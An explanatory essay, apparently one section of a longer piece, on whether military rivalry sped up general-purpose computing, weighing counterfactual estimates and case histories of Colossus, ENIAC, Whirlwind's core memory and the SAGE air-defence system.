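# Did Military Competition Speed Up General-Purpose Computing?

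## What it would mean for military rivalry to speed up computing

General-purpose computing means hardware, software and methods that people can use for many tasks rather than one. Defence ministries paid for much of its early development. During the Second World War, British codebreakers and the US Army commissioned electronic calculating machines. In the 1950s the US Air Force bought computers to track Soviet bombers, and from the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (DARPA after 1972), funded computer networks and much of American research in artificial intelligence. In 1983 DARPA started Strategic Computing, a ten-year programme costing about $1 billion, whose declared goal was machine intelligence. Economists and historians have long disagreed about what this spending changed. The disagreement now also matters to forecasts, because people who expect a race between states to speed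 up general AI often cite the computer as a precedent.

The economist Tyler Cowen made the popular case in a June 2014 New York Times column, which Econlib's *And also versus Julian Simon and Alex Field* quotes and disputes. Cowen listed nuclear power, the computer and the modern aircraft as inventions that the American government pushed along to beat the Axis powers and, later, to win the Cold War. In this argument, governments that fear a war make decisions and commit money sooner than they otherwise would. Cowen attributed the effect to the prospect of war, not to the fighting itself, which destroys wealth. Applied to AI, the argument is that two states afraid of each other would reach general AI sooner than two that were not.

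Opponents make two objections. The first is that the military bought technology that was coming anyway. *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (Ruttan, 2006) recounts the historian John Nef's 1950 argument that war seems to produce inventions because governments buy so much in wartime, and that these purchases draw on advances scientists had already made. The science writer Matt Ridley makes a similar argument about computing. In a passage from *How Innovation Works* reprinted by Cafe Hayek (2020), he holds that electronic, digital, programmable, general-purpose devices would "undoubtedly" have existed by 1945 without a war.

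The other complaint is distortion, meaning that people, money or designs shift towards military needs in ways that serve general use less well. *Militarised technology* gives the example of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, which worked closely with manufacturers on machines for high-speed numerical calculation. In passages of *The Closed World* read aloud on the podcast The Cache Flush (2023), the historian Paul Edwards argues that military aims both sped up computing and steered it in particular directions. If Edwards is right, evidence of distortion is not evidence against acceleration.

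### Rivalry, research money, purchases and control

A good deal of the quarrel comes from treating four separate causes as one.

Military competition, strictly speaking, is a motive. A state spends or acts because it fears another state's military strength, even if that fear is mistaken. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that American experts of the late 1950s believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles; a 1961 intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, against about forty American missiles. The scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared a German one, but Hitler decided in June 1942 not to pursue one quickly. In both cases the fear still led the United States to build its weapons sooner. Such fear can also waste effort. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, cited in the same article, warns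 that a state could fake progress in AI and lead its rivals to chase capabilities that nobody can achieve.

Research money is different, because a government can pay for research without having an enemy. The economist Robert Higgs, reviewing Ruttan's book in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth*, calls the military label "almost incidental" and says Washington has simply spent most heavily on research when it could call the spending defence. On that view, a civilian ministry with the same budget would have done as well. But the American record gives some reason to doubt that a civilian ministry would have got that budget. By Ruttan's account, defence and related work took at least two thirds of federal research and development spending in almost every year since the Second World War.

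Military funding speeds progress most where firms have little reason to invest, because a product is too far off or competitors would share the benefit. The National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999) gives the example of early AI, where IBM and AT&T cut back their programmes when it appeared that basic research might yield nothing marketable for more than a decade. Military funding can also slow civilian progress if it draws scientists and engineers away from commercial work, which was a common criticism of American defence research during the Cold War.

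Procurement, the buying of finished products, works through the promise of a sale. IBM developed its first production computer, the 701, at its own expense, but it already had letters of intent from 18 Defense Department customers, according to the passages on The Cache Flush. Records of research grants would therefore not show the military's part in that machine. Early purchases also help because manufacturers' costs fall as they gain experience, which economists call a learning curve. A buyer who pays high early prices can help ordinary firms afford the product sooner. In a lecture on his book, Ruttan put defence-related buying at almost 80 percent of semiconductor sales as late as 1960, and he particularly credited procurement with moving new technologies down their learning curves. Purchases help others less when the product is very specialised. Ruttan reports in his book that military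 software contracts often had little direct commercial use for this reason.

Control covers who decides what gets built and who may know about it. The chapter *Military Roots* in Kenneth Flamm's *Creating the Computer* (1988) describes a codebreaking machine that a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed for the US Navy in the 1930s. Only four people at the institute knew of the project. Ridley thinks that computers might have evolved faster without such secrecy, since separate teams would have shared ideas and found other uses for their machines. But military sponsors sometimes helped knowledge spread. The National Research Council notes that DARPA historically encouraged its researchers to publish. The armed services' policy of "second sourcing", which required that a second manufacturer be able to supply the same part, helped new chip firms enter the industry.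 Wartime direction also brought together people who would otherwise have stayed apart. MIT's radar laboratory drew about 4,000 staff from 69 academic institutions.

### Acceleration as a gap between two dates

A counterfactual is an account of what would probably have happened, and when, without the military rivalry. Acceleration is how much earlier a capability arrived than it would have in the counterfactual.

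Suppose an air force, afraid of a neighbour's bombers, pays for a new kind of computer, which first runs in 1950. If a university and an office-equipment firm would have built the same machine in 1953 without the air force, the rivalry accelerated it by three years. If they would have built it in 1950 anyway, the acceleration is zero, even though the air force paid the machine's full cost. The acceleration can also be negative. If the university and the firm would have built it in 1953, but the air force hired their team and kept the computer secret until 1955, engineers outside the military got it two years late.

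Ruttan, unusually, gives specific dates for a world in which neither the Second World War nor the Cold War affected commercial technology. The table compares some of them with the dates in his chronology of what actually happened.

| Step | Actual date | Ruttan's date without the wars | Implied acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-contact transistor | 1947 | 1947 | none |
| Commercial electronic computer (actual: IBM 701) | 1952 | 1960 | 8 years |
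| Integrated circuit made by the planar process | 1958 | 1968 | 10 years |
| Interface message processor, the switching computer of ARPA's network | 1969 | 1992 | 23 years |
| Web browser | 1990 | 2002 | 12 years |

Ruttan calls the timing "clearly subjective", so the individual numbers are not reliable. In his estimate, the wars did not speed up the transistor, which came from Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company. The lead is longest for the network equipment and about half as long for the browser, so a head start at one step does not fully carry over to the next. Because the scenario removes the rivalry, the research money and the purchases all at once, the gaps cannot be attributed to any one of them. The dates also don't show what firms or taxpayers would have done with the money instead.

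Other estimates are less precise. Ruttan quotes Flamm's view that the pace would have been "far slower" without military procurement, and Edwards's that American computer development would have lagged by at least a decade without the money and urgency of the war. Ruttan thinks both understate the effect. Redmond (1975), in *Project Whirlwind*, credits the MIT team behind Whirlwind, a computer later used in air defence, with putting the state of the art a decade ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Ridley guesses that the speed-up was around zero or negative. Because informed writers disagree this much, the answer has to depend mostly on the case histories.

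Counting the inventions that the military funded doesn't show how much sooner they arrived because of that funding. In the invented case above, the air force gets credit for one computer whether the acceleration was three years or none. A real count in the 1960s had the same problem. A Pentagon study called HINDSIGHT traced the "research events" behind twenty weapons systems and found that military need had motivated most of them. The National Science Foundation, the civilian funder of basic science, commissioned a reply called TRACES, which looked much further back than HINDSIGHT's twenty years and found that earlier science with no military purpose had mattered more. The answer depended heavily on when the count began, and neither study estimated when the work would have happened under another sponsor.

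Shares of funding have the same weakness. Flamm estimated that the federal government put $15–20 million into computer development in 1950, most of it military, while industry contributed less than $5 million. Nearly any American computing advance that year would therefore have had some military funding, including advances that would have happened without it.

### Four test questions

The same four questions apply to each of the historical cases below:

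1. Did rivalry cause the effort?
2. Would civilians have done it as soon?
3. Did the result spread to general use?
4. What did the effort displace?

The question about cause is whether the work began, or grew sharply, because officials feared an enemy. Military funding may also have sped up work already under way for commercial or scientific reasons, but rivalry counts as a cause there only if it led to the funding.

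The hardest question to answer is when civilians would have developed general-purpose computers without military rivalry. It is also the question that popular accounts most often skip.

Whether advances spread matters because a secret or highly specialised machine can be years ahead of its time without advancing general-purpose computing. Economists use the term "spillover" for a benefit that reaches people who neither paid for the research nor did it. Spillovers can come through published papers, products, or engineers who change jobs. Ruttan cites the view that one of the greatest contributions of SAGE, the American air defence system, was training a large number of programmers.

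Military work may displace civilian invention. In the Econlib reply to Cowen, the economist David Henderson, borrowing from the nineteenth-century writer Frédéric Bastiat, argues that we see wartime inventions but not the ones that the same people and money would have produced in peace. He also cites the economic historian Alexander Field, who found rapid technical progress in the American economy of the 1930s and noted that every combat aircraft to see major service in the war was on the drawing board before it began. This is a good argument against crediting war with whatever appears during one, but it is weaker against Cowen's claim, which concerns the fear of war. It also has little bearing on computers, which had no comparable set of finished designs waiting in 1939.

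### The evidence, and what tends to go missing from it

Counterfactual history is "always speculative", as the philosopher Jack Copeland warns in *How Different Would the World Be Today*, an essay on Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking. Some kinds of evidence reduce the speculation.

Rival civilian projects are the most direct evidence of how computing might have developed without military rivalry. *Military Roots* lists several from just before America entered the war: George Stibitz's relay calculators at Bell Laboratories, a prototype electronic calculator at the National Cash Register company, John Atanasoff's electronic adder at Iowa State University and a small research effort at IBM. These projects show that civilians had the parts and several of the ideas by 1940, but not that a general-purpose computer was a year or two away. *History of Computer Communications* describes the field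 at the start of the war as theory, a few large calculators and some disconnected research efforts, and finds that the office-machine companies had minimal impact on what followed.

Other countries offer a rough comparison. *Technological Innovation During Protracted War*, a 2015 study of radar and atomic weapons, notes that Germany led atomic research in the 1930s but never built a bomb, and that Japan's forces showed little interest in radar before the war in Europe and lagged far behind. Being at war was therefore not enough to ensure that a country developed these technologies quickly. Military buying played only a minor part in Japan's later computer industry, which Ruttan reports took 25 years of substantial government support, from 1960, to become fully competitive with the American industry. That suggests commercial rivalry can also drive a large state effort, though Japan was catching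 up with machines that already existed, which is easier than inventing them.

Price and purchase records show who bought computers early and what they paid, and therefore whether civilian demand could have sustained the industry through its expensive first years. These records are patchy for the early period because American budgets had no category for computing, and Flamm had to reconstruct the totals. Statistical studies of defence research spending cover many more cases, but they measure whole industries or countries and seldom establish when a particular machine was developed.

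All of this evidence suffers from selection bias. Higgs objects that Ruttan seems to have picked his six technologies because he already knew that government had mattered in each of them, and another *Review article* on the book finds the research too casual to support its conclusions. A list chosen this way can show that military money sometimes helped, but not how often. Failed programmes are also easier to forget than successful ones, which leave industries behind. Inventions that might have been made in peacetime but never were leave even less evidence, which is why, as IEEE-USA InSight observes, the data have always favoured those who say that war stimulates innovation.

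Bias can also lead us to undercount military successes, because secrecy hid some of them for decades and a programme can look like a failure if it is assessed too early. Ruttan admitted that if he had been writing in the mid-1970s, he would have seen little or no commercial importance in ARPA's research on artificial intelligence. A fair sample therefore needs to include rivalries that produced little, as in Soviet computing, and programmes that missed their targets, such as the Pentagon's high-speed chip programme of the 1980s. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the main history of Strategic Computing, concludes that an agency of DARPA's size generally cannot make a technology work before conditions are right for it.

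## Colossus and ENIAC: computers built for the Second World War

Most of the parts of an electronic computer existed before the Second World War. A valve, or vacuum tube, can switch a current thousands of times faster than a relay, the electromagnetic switch used in telephone exchanges. Engineers had known since 1919 how to store one bit with valves, and the physicist Charles Wynn-Williams built a valve counter at Cambridge in 1929. Tommy Flowers, an engineer at the British Post Office, which ran the telephone system, spent the late 1930s trying to make exchanges electronic. Flowers recalls in *The Design of Colossus* (1983) that by 1939 he was confident any electromechanical switching or data-processing machine could have an electronic equivalent. But electronic exchanges cost far too much to be practical. In 1942 the Post Office sent him to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre,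 where he met a problem that needed his pre-war work "no matter what the cost".

### Colossus: counting matches against a cipher

The German army sent its highest-level messages by teleprinter, using a Lorenz cipher machine. A teleprinter represents each character as five bits. The Lorenz machine disguised each bit by adding two more to it, one from a chi wheel and one from a psi wheel, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The chi wheels turned with every character, while the psi wheels moved irregularly. To read a message, the codebreakers needed the pattern of pins on each wheel and each wheel's starting position. The starting positions changed with every message, and there were 22 million possible combinations for the five chi wheels alone.

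Late in 1942 the mathematician Bill Tutte found a way to test two chi wheels separately from the rest. His method used the changes from one character to the next. If ΔZ is the change in a bit of the intercepted message and Δχ is the change in the matching chi wheel, the test at each point in the message is whether

ΔZ₁ + ΔZ₂ + Δχ₁ + Δχ₂ = 0.

With the two chi wheels in the wrong position, the sum is 0 about half the time. In the right position, their effect cancels out and the sum is 0 slightly more often, because the psi wheels sometimes stood still and German text has regularities such as doubled letters. If the sum is 0 for 54 percent of characters at the right setting, a 5,000-character message gives a count of about 2,700 there and about 2,500, give or take 35, at a wrong setting. The two wheels had 41 and 31 positions, so testing every setting required 41 × 31 = 1,271 counts.

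Colossus did the counting faster than an earlier machine, Heath Robinson, which ran two loops of paper tape in step at 2,000 characters a second, one carrying the message and the other the wheel patterns. The tapes tore and were hard to synchronise. In February 1943 Flowers proposed generating the wheel patterns with valves, so that the machine needed only the message tape, which could then run at 5,000 characters a second. At that speed, 1,271 passes through a 5,000-character message take about 21 minutes. When a count passed a threshold the operator had chosen, an electric typewriter printed the count and the wheel positions.

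The first Colossus had about 1,600 valves. *Contextualizing Colossus* (Haigh and Priestley, 2020) reports that it reached Bletchley Park on 18 January 1944 and by March was handling around 15 messages a day, compared with one for each Robinson machine. Later versions had 2,400 valves and tested five wheel positions in each pass. Ten Colossi were working when Germany surrendered.

The archives contradict popular accounts that Flowers built Colossus against official resistance and partly with his own money. Haigh and Priestley found that in February 1943 Churchill's chief military adviser authorised "every facility in the way of staff and materials" for mechanising the attack on the cipher. This priority mattered because the Post Office had by then lost many of its engineers to conscription.

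But wartime priority didn't guarantee a working machine. In mid-1942 the US Army's codebreakers began work on the "Freak", which also combined paper tape with electronic counters. They abandoned it two years later because it never worked reliably. The US Navy's Amber arrived after the Allied victory and made 800 tests a second instead of the planned 335,000. Haigh and Priestley credit the Post Office's success partly to its peacetime experience with telephone equipment that had to run unattended around the clock.

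Colossus was not a general-purpose machine. Its users could choose which bits to combine and what to count, but they could not change the basic sequence of operations, and the machine could not use one count to decide what to calculate next. Haigh and Priestley (2018), in *Colossus and Programmability*, conclude that it was neither programmable nor a computer. Priestley and Haigh (2019), in *Colossus*, considered whether it could have done other jobs and found that it could add by counting, but they found no practical way to make it subtract. It could multiply only small numbers, and doing so took an impractical amount of hand plugging. But Flowers considered it comparable to ENIAC in conception and processing power. Howard Campaigne, an American codebreaker who used the machine, remembered demonstrations in number theory that were more ingenious than effective.

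### ENIAC: following a shell through the air

ENIAC, the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer, did arithmetic. The US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory produced firing tables, which told gunners how to aim, and a typical table required around 3,000 calculated trajectories. There is no simple formula for a shell's path, because air resistance depends on the shell's speed and height. If x is the distance travelled, y is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, the equations are roughly

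x″ = −E·x′ and y″ = −E·y′ − g,

where one prime mark means speed, two mean acceleration, and E is a drag factor that changes throughout the flight. To solve the equations, a person or a machine divides the flight into short steps. Each step consists of looking up E for the current speed and height, calculating the new speed and moving the shell a little further along. The steps continue until the shell lands.

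A person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate a 60-second trajectory. The differential analyser, a mechanical device that represented quantities with rotating shafts, needed about 15 minutes, and ENIAC needed 30 seconds. At those rates, a full table would take 60,000 hours of human work, a month of continuous running on the analyser, or about a day on ENIAC.

John Mauchly, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, proposed an electronic calculator in August 1942 but found no sponsor. The Army agreed to pay in the spring of 1943, when its laboratory was falling behind with the tables. Mauchly and the engineer J. Presper Eckert led the design of the machine, which had about 18,000 valves, could do 5,000 additions a second and cost about $487,000. They finished it too late for the war. Its first major job, in December 1945, was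 a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

ENIAC could do that job because it could calculate far more than trajectories. It had 20 accumulators, which each stored a number and could add to it, and units for multiplying, dividing and looking up values. To set up a problem, operators ran cables between the units and turned switches, so that a pulse from one unit started the next operation. A unit called the master programmer counted repetitions and moved the calculation from one sequence to another. This design made ENIAC programmable, but programming it was slow. Haigh, Priestley and Rope's *Engineering “The Miracle of the ENIAC”* quotes a member of the laboratory's staff who compared each set-up to designing a new special-purpose computer out of ENIAC's parts.

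ENIAC's users later found a way to avoid recabling it for each new program. Around April 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann realised that one permanent arrangement of cables could recognise a list of numbered instructions. Adele Goldstine, Jean Bartik and others worked out the details. Programmers could then enter a program by turning the knobs on ENIAC's function tables, which the designers had meant for constants such as drag values. The physicist Nick Metropolis completed the conversion in April 1948. Two months later, the Manchester "Baby" ran a 17-line program. The Computer History Museum's *Programming the ENIAC* notes that many textbooks treat that run as the birth of the stored-program computer. ENIAC could not alter the instructions in its tables, whereas the Baby kept its program in electronic memory.

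### How ENIAC led to the stored program

The conversion used a method from the plans for ENIAC's successor, EDVAC, which the Army commissioned in the summer of 1944. Earlier programmable calculators read their instructions from paper tape, which was fast enough for relay arithmetic but too slow for valves. ENIAC's designers had solved this problem with cables, but these took a long time to set up. Von Neumann's *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which circulated within the ENIAC team in April 1945, proposed keeping the instructions in a large electronic memory alongside the data. The machine could then fetch instructions at electronic speed, and users could change its task by loading new ones.

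Historians still dispute how much of the report was von Neumann's work and how much came from Eckert and Mauchly. They usually treat the stored program as the dividing line between modern computers and older machines, but Haigh, Priestley and Rope find the phrase confusing and replace it with three narrower ideas in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept*. The stored program solved a problem that arose only once arithmetic became electronic, so if the war brought electronic arithmetic forward, it probably brought the stored program forward too.

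### What civilians had before the war money came

Four other computing projects began before their countries were fighting.

| Builder | Machine | First working | Parts | Main early funding | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Stibitz, Bell Laboratories | Complex Number Calculator | 1940 | Relays | The telephone company | Arithmetic with complex numbers |
| Konrad Zuse, Berlin | Z3 | 1941 | Relays | Private money, then partly a German aviation institute | Programmable from punched film |
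| John Atanasoff, Iowa State | Atanasoff–Berry Computer | 1942, never reliably | About 300 valves | His college and a foundation | Systems of linear equations |
| Howard Aiken, Harvard, with IBM | Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays and rotating counters | IBM | Programmable from paper tape |

Programmable calculation was clearly coming anyway. Aiken proposed the Mark I for scientific work in 1937, and IBM agreed to build it in 1939. But it took about six seconds to do one multiplication, while ENIAC could do more than 300 per second. The programmable machines that Stibitz went on to build at Bell Laboratories during the war also used relays.

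Atanasoff had the clearest head start in electronics, with a working prototype by the end of 1939. Mauchly visited him in June 1941, and in 1973 an American court ruled that ENIAC's inventors had taken basic ideas from him, though some historians still contest this. But Atanasoff's machine could solve only one kind of problem, and it recorded intermediate results by burning marks into paper with sparks, which never worked reliably enough. He left for naval research in 1942, and the machine "spent the war abandoned in a basement", according to Haigh and Priestley.

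In Germany, Zuse's friend Helmut Schreyer had been experimenting with valve circuits since the late 1930s. He and Zuse proposed an electronic computer with about 2,000 valves. German officials refused to fund it because it would take about two years and they expected to win the war sooner. They did support Zuse's relay machines, and the aircraft company Henschel used two of his special-purpose calculators in making guided bombs. An air raid destroyed the Z3 in 1943. In Britain that year, some people suggested to Flowers that the war would end before Colossus was ready. The Post Office engineers thought they could build it within a year and went ahead. Both governments were fighting for survival by then, so military competition alone does not explain why only one got an electronic machine.

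Matt Ridley believes a general-purpose electronic computer could still have appeared by 1945 in peacetime. The work of Zuse and Schreyer comes closest to supporting him, because they already had a programmable machine and working valve circuits, and peace would have spared them conscription and bombing. But they lacked a sponsor. Atanasoff had only a few thousand dollars in grants, and Flowers's electronic exchanges were too expensive for peacetime use.

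Without the war, IBM would have been the most likely civilian funder of a general-purpose electronic computer. In January 1948 it completed the Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator at its own expense, using more than 12,000 valves as well as relays. By then its engineers knew about ENIAC and had wartime experience of electronics, so without the war IBM would probably have built the machine later. A date in the early 1950s seems reasonable, which would mean the war brought the general-purpose electronic computer forward by roughly five to eight years, though nobody can establish the figure precisely.

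### Openness in Philadelphia and secrecy in Britain

The Army unveiled ENIAC in February 1946, and the New York Times put it on the front page. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer on the project, had already sent copies of the EDVAC report to people outside the team. From 8 July to 30 August 1946, the Moore School taught engineers and scientists from across the United States, and a few from Britain, how to design electronic computers. ENIAC stood in the same building, but the organisers considered its design so outdated that they had not planned to let the students use it. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University attended the final weeks and then built EDSAC, a stored-program computer that began running in 1949.

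Unlike ENIAC, Colossus remained secret for three decades, probably in large part because of what it would have revealed. A rival could learn little from a calculator for firing tables, whereas Colossus would have shown that Britain could break the kind of cipher it was built to attack. Alan Turing's war work was still a complete mystery to outsiders when Randell, a computer scientist, began looking into it in about 1971 (Randell, 2012). In 1976 he surprised a meeting of computer pioneers with the first public account of Colossus.

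Jack Copeland has suggested that the personal computer and the Internet might have arrived a decade or more earlier if the Colossus machines had been available to scientists from 1945. This is hard to reconcile with what the machines could do. Max Newman, the mathematician who ran the section that used them, judged in June 1945 that they would have no further use once work on the cipher ended. He proposed keeping two and saving the counters and tape readers from the others for computer research. The Americans turned down a Colossus but wanted a Robinson, which could compare any two tapes.

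The people involved with Colossus did more for later computing than the machines did. Flowers thought that Turing, Newman and others turned to computers straight after the war because Colossus had shown them what electronics could do. Newman set up the Manchester laboratory where the Baby computer ran in 1948. Turing designed a computer called ACE for the National Physical Laboratory. Flowers preferred to work on telephone exchanges, but two of his engineers, Allen Coombs and William Chandler, built a computer called MOSAIC.

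Secrecy still did harm, because it prevented other engineers from learning how the Post Office kept thousands of valves working. Colossus was doing a full load of work within two months of delivery, whereas Haigh and Priestley found that comparable electronic machines of the 1940s and early 1950s typically needed about a year after completion to become reliable. Publication might have saved some teams months of trouble, which is much less than Copeland's decade.

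### Answers to the four test questions

Military rivalry caused both projects. Bletchley Park needed Colossus to read enemy messages. The Army paid for ENIAC because it needed firing tables in wartime, after nobody had acted on Mauchly's earlier proposal.

Without the war, civilians would still have had slow programmable calculators at about the same time, since IBM and Zuse were already building them. A general-purpose electronic computer would probably not have arrived until the early 1950s. Nobody outside the war effort would have had a reason to build Colossus.

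ENIAC's results spread quickly, mostly through the EDVAC report and the 1946 course. Colossus contributed through the people who had worked on it, who could use what they had learned without revealing where they had learned it.

The war also interrupted Atanasoff's and Zuse's work and took Flowers away from electronic exchanges. These setbacks reduce the amount by which the war sped up computing, but probably don't cancel it, because none of the three had the money for a large general-purpose electronic machine.

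## Whirlwind and SAGE: computers for American air defence

Whirlwind began in 1944 as part of a flight simulator. The US Navy was paying for a new trainer for each model of warplane, and Captain Luis de Florez, who ran its work on training devices, wanted one machine that could imitate any of them. MIT took the contract, and Jay Forrester, a young engineer there, led the work on the computer. In a simulator, the pilot moves the controls, the computer solves the equations of flight, and the instruments respond. Unlike ENIAC, a simulator's computer has to work in real time, finishing each calculation before the pilot would notice a delay.

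Forrester first tried an analogue computer, which represents quantities by voltages or the positions of shafts, but gave it up at the end of 1945 because it would have been too slow. He had also heard about ENIAC. A year later his group was designing a general-purpose digital computer, and nobody ever built the simulator. For speed, the computer moved all 16 bits of a number at once instead of one after another.

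### The Navy's doubts and the Air Force's money

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Forrester originally planned a two-year project costing $875,000, but by 1947 his estimate for the computer was almost $3 million. In 1949 Whirlwind took nearly 65 percent of the mathematics budget of the Office of Naval Research, which funded research for the Navy. Other computers of the time cost much less. UNIVAC, a commercial machine by ENIAC's designers, was expected to cost $400,000 to $500,000. In December 1949 a Defense Department panel recommended that the Navy stop paying to complete Whirlwind unless it found a use for the machine. The panel also complained that American researchers were doing too little work on real-time computing, although Whirlwind was the country's most advanced real-time project.

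By then the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb, in August 1949, several years earlier than American officials expected. Intelligence reports suggested that Soviet bombers could get through American air defences. Those defences relied on people to collect and interpret radar reports, and a large raid would have overwhelmed them. The Air Force asked George Valley, a physicist at MIT, to lead a committee on the problem. A colleague told Valley about Whirlwind, and he went to see it on 27 January 1950.

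According to Redmond, Whirlwind's prospects changed in one day. On the morning of 6 March 1950, Navy and MIT officials agreed that the project would receive only $250,000 from the Navy the following year, less than a quarter of its previous budget. That afternoon Valley offered about $500,000 from the Air Force for experiments in air defence. The Navy eventually spent roughly $3.6 million on Whirlwind and the Air Force $13.8 million.

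Without the Air Force, Whirlwind would probably have survived as a smaller project for scientific calculations and a few naval studies. The Soviet test therefore mattered more for Whirlwind's size and purpose than for its survival. Luck also helped, since Valley worked at the same institute as Forrester, and Forrester and his deputy, Robert Everett, could show him two reports from 1947 on using computers to hunt submarines, which involved problems similar to those of air defence.

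In each of three trials on 20 April 1951, Whirlwind used radar data to guide a fighter from about 40 miles away to within 1,000 yards of a target aircraft. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory that year, at the Air Force's request, to develop a complete air defence system.

### Magnetic-core memory

Whirlwind's weakest part was its memory, which stored bits as spots of electric charge inside special cathode-ray tubes. In early 1950 each tube held 256 bits and cost about $1,500, and the laboratory could make only one or two good ones a week. Some parts of a tube worked for over an hour without an error, while others failed within five minutes.

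Air defence required computers to be both fast and reliable. A computer fetches its instructions and data from memory, so slow memory limits how fast it can work. If its memory fails during a raid, an air-defence computer loses track of the bombers, whereas someone who finds an error in a firing table can run the calculation again.

Forrester's solution was to store each bit in a core, a small ring of magnetic material. A current in a wire threaded through the ring magnetises the ring clockwise or anticlockwise, depending on which way the current flows. The ring stays magnetised after the current stops. One direction of magnetisation represents 1 and the other 0.

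Separate switches for every ring would have cost too much, so Forrester arranged the rings in a grid, with a wire through each row and each column. If I is a current strong enough to flip a ring, the computer sends I/2 along one row and I/2 along one column. The ring where the two wires cross receives

I/2 + I/2 = I

and flips. The other rings on those wires receive only I/2 and stay as they were. In a 32 × 32 grid, 64 wires can therefore select any of 1,024 rings. But each selection also sends half the current through 62 other rings. The material needs a sharp threshold, so that these rings keep their bits however often this happens.

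To read a ring, the computer sends currents that set it to 0. If the ring held a 1, it flips, and the change in its magnetism creates a pulse in a separate wire threaded through every ring in the grid. If it held a 0, there is almost no pulse. Reading erases a 1, so the computer has to write it back immediately. Whirlwind used a stack of 16 grids, one for each bit of a number, and read the same position in all of them at once.

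Finding a suitable material took about four years. Forrester began testing rings in June 1949, and that autumn he gave the work to a graduate student, William Papian. Metal rings gave clear signals but switched much more slowly than ferrites, which are magnetic ceramics.

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1949 | Single metal rings | Switched in about 30 microseconds (millionths of a second), down from 10,000 |
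| October 1950 | 2 × 2 grid of metal rings | Selection by two currents worked |
| End of 1951 | 16 × 16 grid of metal rings | Ran for considerable periods without errors |
| May 1952 | 16 × 16 grid of ferrite rings | Switched in one microsecond or less |
| May 1953 | 16 ferrite grids, each 32 × 32, in a test computer | Highly reliable |
| August 1953 | First core memory installed in Whirlwind | Access time fell from 25 microseconds with tubes to 9 |

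Core memory was nearly three times as fast as the tubes and ended the constant work of checking and replacing them. It soon displaced other kinds of main memory and remained dominant until 1973.

Forrester ran his first tests two months before the first Soviet atomic test, while the Navy was still funding the work. Fear of Soviet bombers therefore didn't prompt the invention, though it motivated the funding for much of the development.

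An Wang, a physicist in Howard Aiken's laboratory at Harvard, developed a way to store bits in magnetic rings independently of Forrester and applied for a patent in October 1949. He realised that a machine could restore a ring's contents after reading it. In his design, bits moved along a line of rings, so the computer had to wait for the bit it needed, whereas Forrester's grid gave direct access to any bit. Jan Rajchman, at the electronics company RCA, developed a similar grid at about the same time as Forrester.

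### How SAGE guided an interceptor

Lincoln Laboratory's system became SAGE, short for Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. It divided the United States into sectors, each with a direction centre that controlled air defence in its area. Everett, Zraket and Bennington, in *A Data Processing System for Air Defense*, explain how a centre worked:

1. Radars detected aircraft and sent their positions to the centre as digital signals over telephone lines.
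2. The computer put reports from different radars onto one map, matched them to aircraft it was already following, and calculated each aircraft's position and velocity.
3. It updated the operators' screens every two and a half seconds.
4. Operators identified aircraft, with the help of flight plans and other information, and decided which fighters or missiles to send.
5. The computer worked out where an interceptor could meet its target and transmitted directions to it.

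The last step involves predicting where the target will be. Suppose a bomber is 60 miles north of a fighter and flying east at 400 miles an hour, while the fighter can fly at 500. If they meet after t hours, the bomber will have flown 400t miles and the fighter 500t miles. By Pythagoras's theorem,

(400t)² + 60² = (500t)²,

which gives t = 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The fighter should aim for a point 80 miles east and 60 miles north of its starting position. If the bomber turns, the answer changes. Even without a turn, a radar report that is ten seconds old puts the bomber more than a mile from its true position. The computer therefore had to keep repeating the calculation, often for many aircraft at once.

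Each centre's computer system contained almost 60,000 valves. It included two identical computers, so that one could take over if the other failed. Each computer could carry out about 75,000 instructions a second and had a core memory of 8,192 32-bit words. IBM, which built the machines, says a system weighed 250 tons and took up an acre of floor space.

When the network was completed in 1963, it had 24 direction centres and three higher-level combat centres, according to MITRE's *The SAGE Story*. Estimates of the total cost, which covers far more than computers, are usually between $8 billion and $12 billion, but *History of Computing #1* in Dr. Dobb's notes that the official figure is still classified.

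The programming was also on a new scale. The main air-defence program had 75,000 instructions in 1957, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts the total for all the software at about a million. A trade-press article, I-Connect007's *Happy's Tech Talk #9*, estimates that SAGE employed a fifth of the world's programmers at its peak.

### What IBM and its customers gained

IBM says SAGE provided 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. The company built 56 computers for the system and had more than 7,000 employees working on the project by 1958. The National Research Council puts IBM's earnings from the computers at over $500 million. At IBM's price of $30 million per machine, the total would be nearly $1.7 billion, so the exact amount is uncertain.

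Through the contract, IBM also learned how to manufacture core memory and keep large computers running around the clock, and gained experience connecting a central computer to distant users by telephone line. It soon used an improved core memory in the 704, a computer it sold to scientific and engineering customers.

That experience was especially useful for SABRE, the reservation system that IBM developed with American Airlines and completed in 1964. An airline has to keep one record of available seats and update it immediately, or agents in two cities may sell the same seat. In SAGE, too, many people used and changed a shared record on a central computer. American Airlines had been tracking seats with simpler machines since the 1940s, so it had its own reasons to want a system like SABRE, but the SAGE program had funded much of the learning that made one practical.

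People carried other knowledge out of the project. By 1963, the System Development Corporation, a non-profit that split off from RAND to write SAGE's software, had trained more than 10,000 people in computing, and about 6,000 of them had left for other employers. To make leaving easy, it did not oppose recruitment by other firms or raise salaries to match their offers. Kenneth Olsen, an engineer on Whirlwind, founded the Digital Equipment Corporation and said that it was based entirely on Whirlwind technology. Two later directors of ARPA's computing office also came from Lincoln Laboratory.

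### Missiles and the cost of the detour

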